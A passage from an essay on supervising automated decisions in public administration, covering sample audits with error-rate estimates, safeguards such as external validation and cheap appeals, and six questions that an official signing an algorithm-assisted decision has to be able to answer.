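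Someone has to write believable test files and keep track of them. If managers use the results to rate individual officials, those officials may start rejecting correct outputs to be safe. The experiments with radiologists and caseworkers used the same technique, so it can measure whether people detect errors, but they didn't test whether repeating it makes people more alert.

In a sample audit, experienced officials look for real errors by deciding confirmed cases again without seeing the automated output. At half an hour each, 300 cases take 150 hours, or about 3,300 euros in average pay. If the officials find nine wrong decisions, the error rate is 3% in the sample and probably between 1.4% and 5.6% overall. If they find none, the true rate is probably below 1%. A sample of this size provides little information about small groups, so an office worried about self-employed claimants has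 to draw extra files from that group.

Auditors can also miss the same errors as the system. If the archive is wrong and they check the decision against it, they will confirm the error, so for some of the files they should contact the applicant.

### Excluding machine learning, or compensating for it

Marchetti sees two options for machine-learning systems that nobody can explain. Administrations could exclude them because people can't properly supervise them. She worries that this would waste much of AI's potential, since it would tend to rule out systems that only help to prepare a decision. Administrations could instead allow them with safeguards that partly make up for what people can't understand.

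One safeguard is to assess a system's impact before using it, with tests for accuracy and bias. Huyskes mentions an American proposal to publish the code and training data so that researchers and auditors can comment, but notes that even this might not allow real scrutiny of complex models, and that suppliers could invoke intellectual property. An informant at the data protection authority also told her that administrations that refuse to share a data protection impact assessment often haven't done one.

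At a minimum, Marchetti would require experts to validate the system. They could come from a private firm other than the developer or from a public body, such as a national agency or regional technical offices. Regional offices would suit small municipalities, which could use a system that the region had tested, much as police officers rely on an approved speed camera. Each municipality would still have to check that its applicants resemble those in the test.

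Her other safeguard is a quick, informal and cheap appeal to a person within the administration. If an office refuses 10,000 applications and one applicant in 20 appeals, spending an hour on each appeal would take 500 hours, while spending an hour on every refusal would take 10,000.

She doubts that such appeals can work because, she argues, a reviewer would have to be able to replicate the algorithm's decision process to correct an output. This seems too strict for many benefits. A reviewer who decides afresh whether somebody needs constant care has to know the law and the person's condition, and should preferably not see the score. Her doubt is justified for rankings, because a reviewer can't tell whether Anna belongs in the top 10% of applicants without assessing the others too.

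She also expects that one successful appeal against a faulty or biased model will probably undermine the whole mass procedure and cancel out the time that automation saved. That loss is real, but the fault would have harmed the other applicants even if nobody had appealed. The greater risk may be that the administration accepts the ruling in one case and leaves the system unchanged, as happened with Robodebt. Reviewers therefore need a way to report a fault to someone with the power to suspend the system.

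Safeguards seem good enough when a model only selects which files an official will investigate. When the model's score would decide the case, excluding the model is easier to defend, because validation can make it more accurate but won't give refused applicants reasons they can contest.

### What the signatory still has to know

Under all these arrangements, the official who signs a decision could still understand nothing about it. Costantino describes an official who formally takes a decision that artificial intelligence has in substance already taken, and who can't understand, supplement or correct it. Dividing the knowledge could make this more common, because the testers may assume that officials will notice odd cases, while the officials assume that the testers have dealt with them.

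Experts within the administration also cannot help an official who has no time to consult them. Marchetti reports that officers of Frontex, the EU border agency, have about 12 seconds to decide whether to inspect a traveller the system has flagged.

The signatory doesn't need to know how to build or audit the system. But some knowledge has to stay with them, because only they bring the output together with a particular person's case. Before adopting an output, they should be able to answer these questions:

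1. What does the law require here, and what did the software actually check?
2. Which of the decisive facts has a person confirmed, and how?
3. What could matter in this case that the system had no way of knowing?
4. How often is this kind of output wrong, and for which people?
5. What reasons can the decision give without relying on the score?
6. Who can look into a doubt, and can the decision wait for their answer?

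Colleagues can supply much of this in advance on a one-page sheet. The lawyers and analysts who wrote the specification can answer the first question, and the auditors can add the error rates. The sheet can also include a contact person. For each case, the signatory has to answer the questions about facts, missing information and reasons.

If an attendance allowance were missing, the sheet would include a warning that the applicant may still be entitled to it. The official would phone the applicant, learn of a court ruling in their favour, ask for a copy and hold the rejection. An official who knew only that the check had failed would have signed the rejection.

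A director who adopts 210,000 teacher transfers at once can't answer for each one, but can answer for the list as a whole if they know which rules the testers checked it against, how many postings in a sample were wrong, and how a teacher can get a mistake corrected before moving house. If nobody has drawn a sample, the director has no estimate of how many postings are wrong and shouldn't sign yet.

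The questions can also be used to check whether the office has allowed enough time. If answering them takes ten minutes and the schedule allows four, more training won't solve the problem. Managers can check for rubber-stamping by asking officials each month about a few decisions they signed. An official who can recite the sheet but can't name any fact from the file was probably rubber-stamping.
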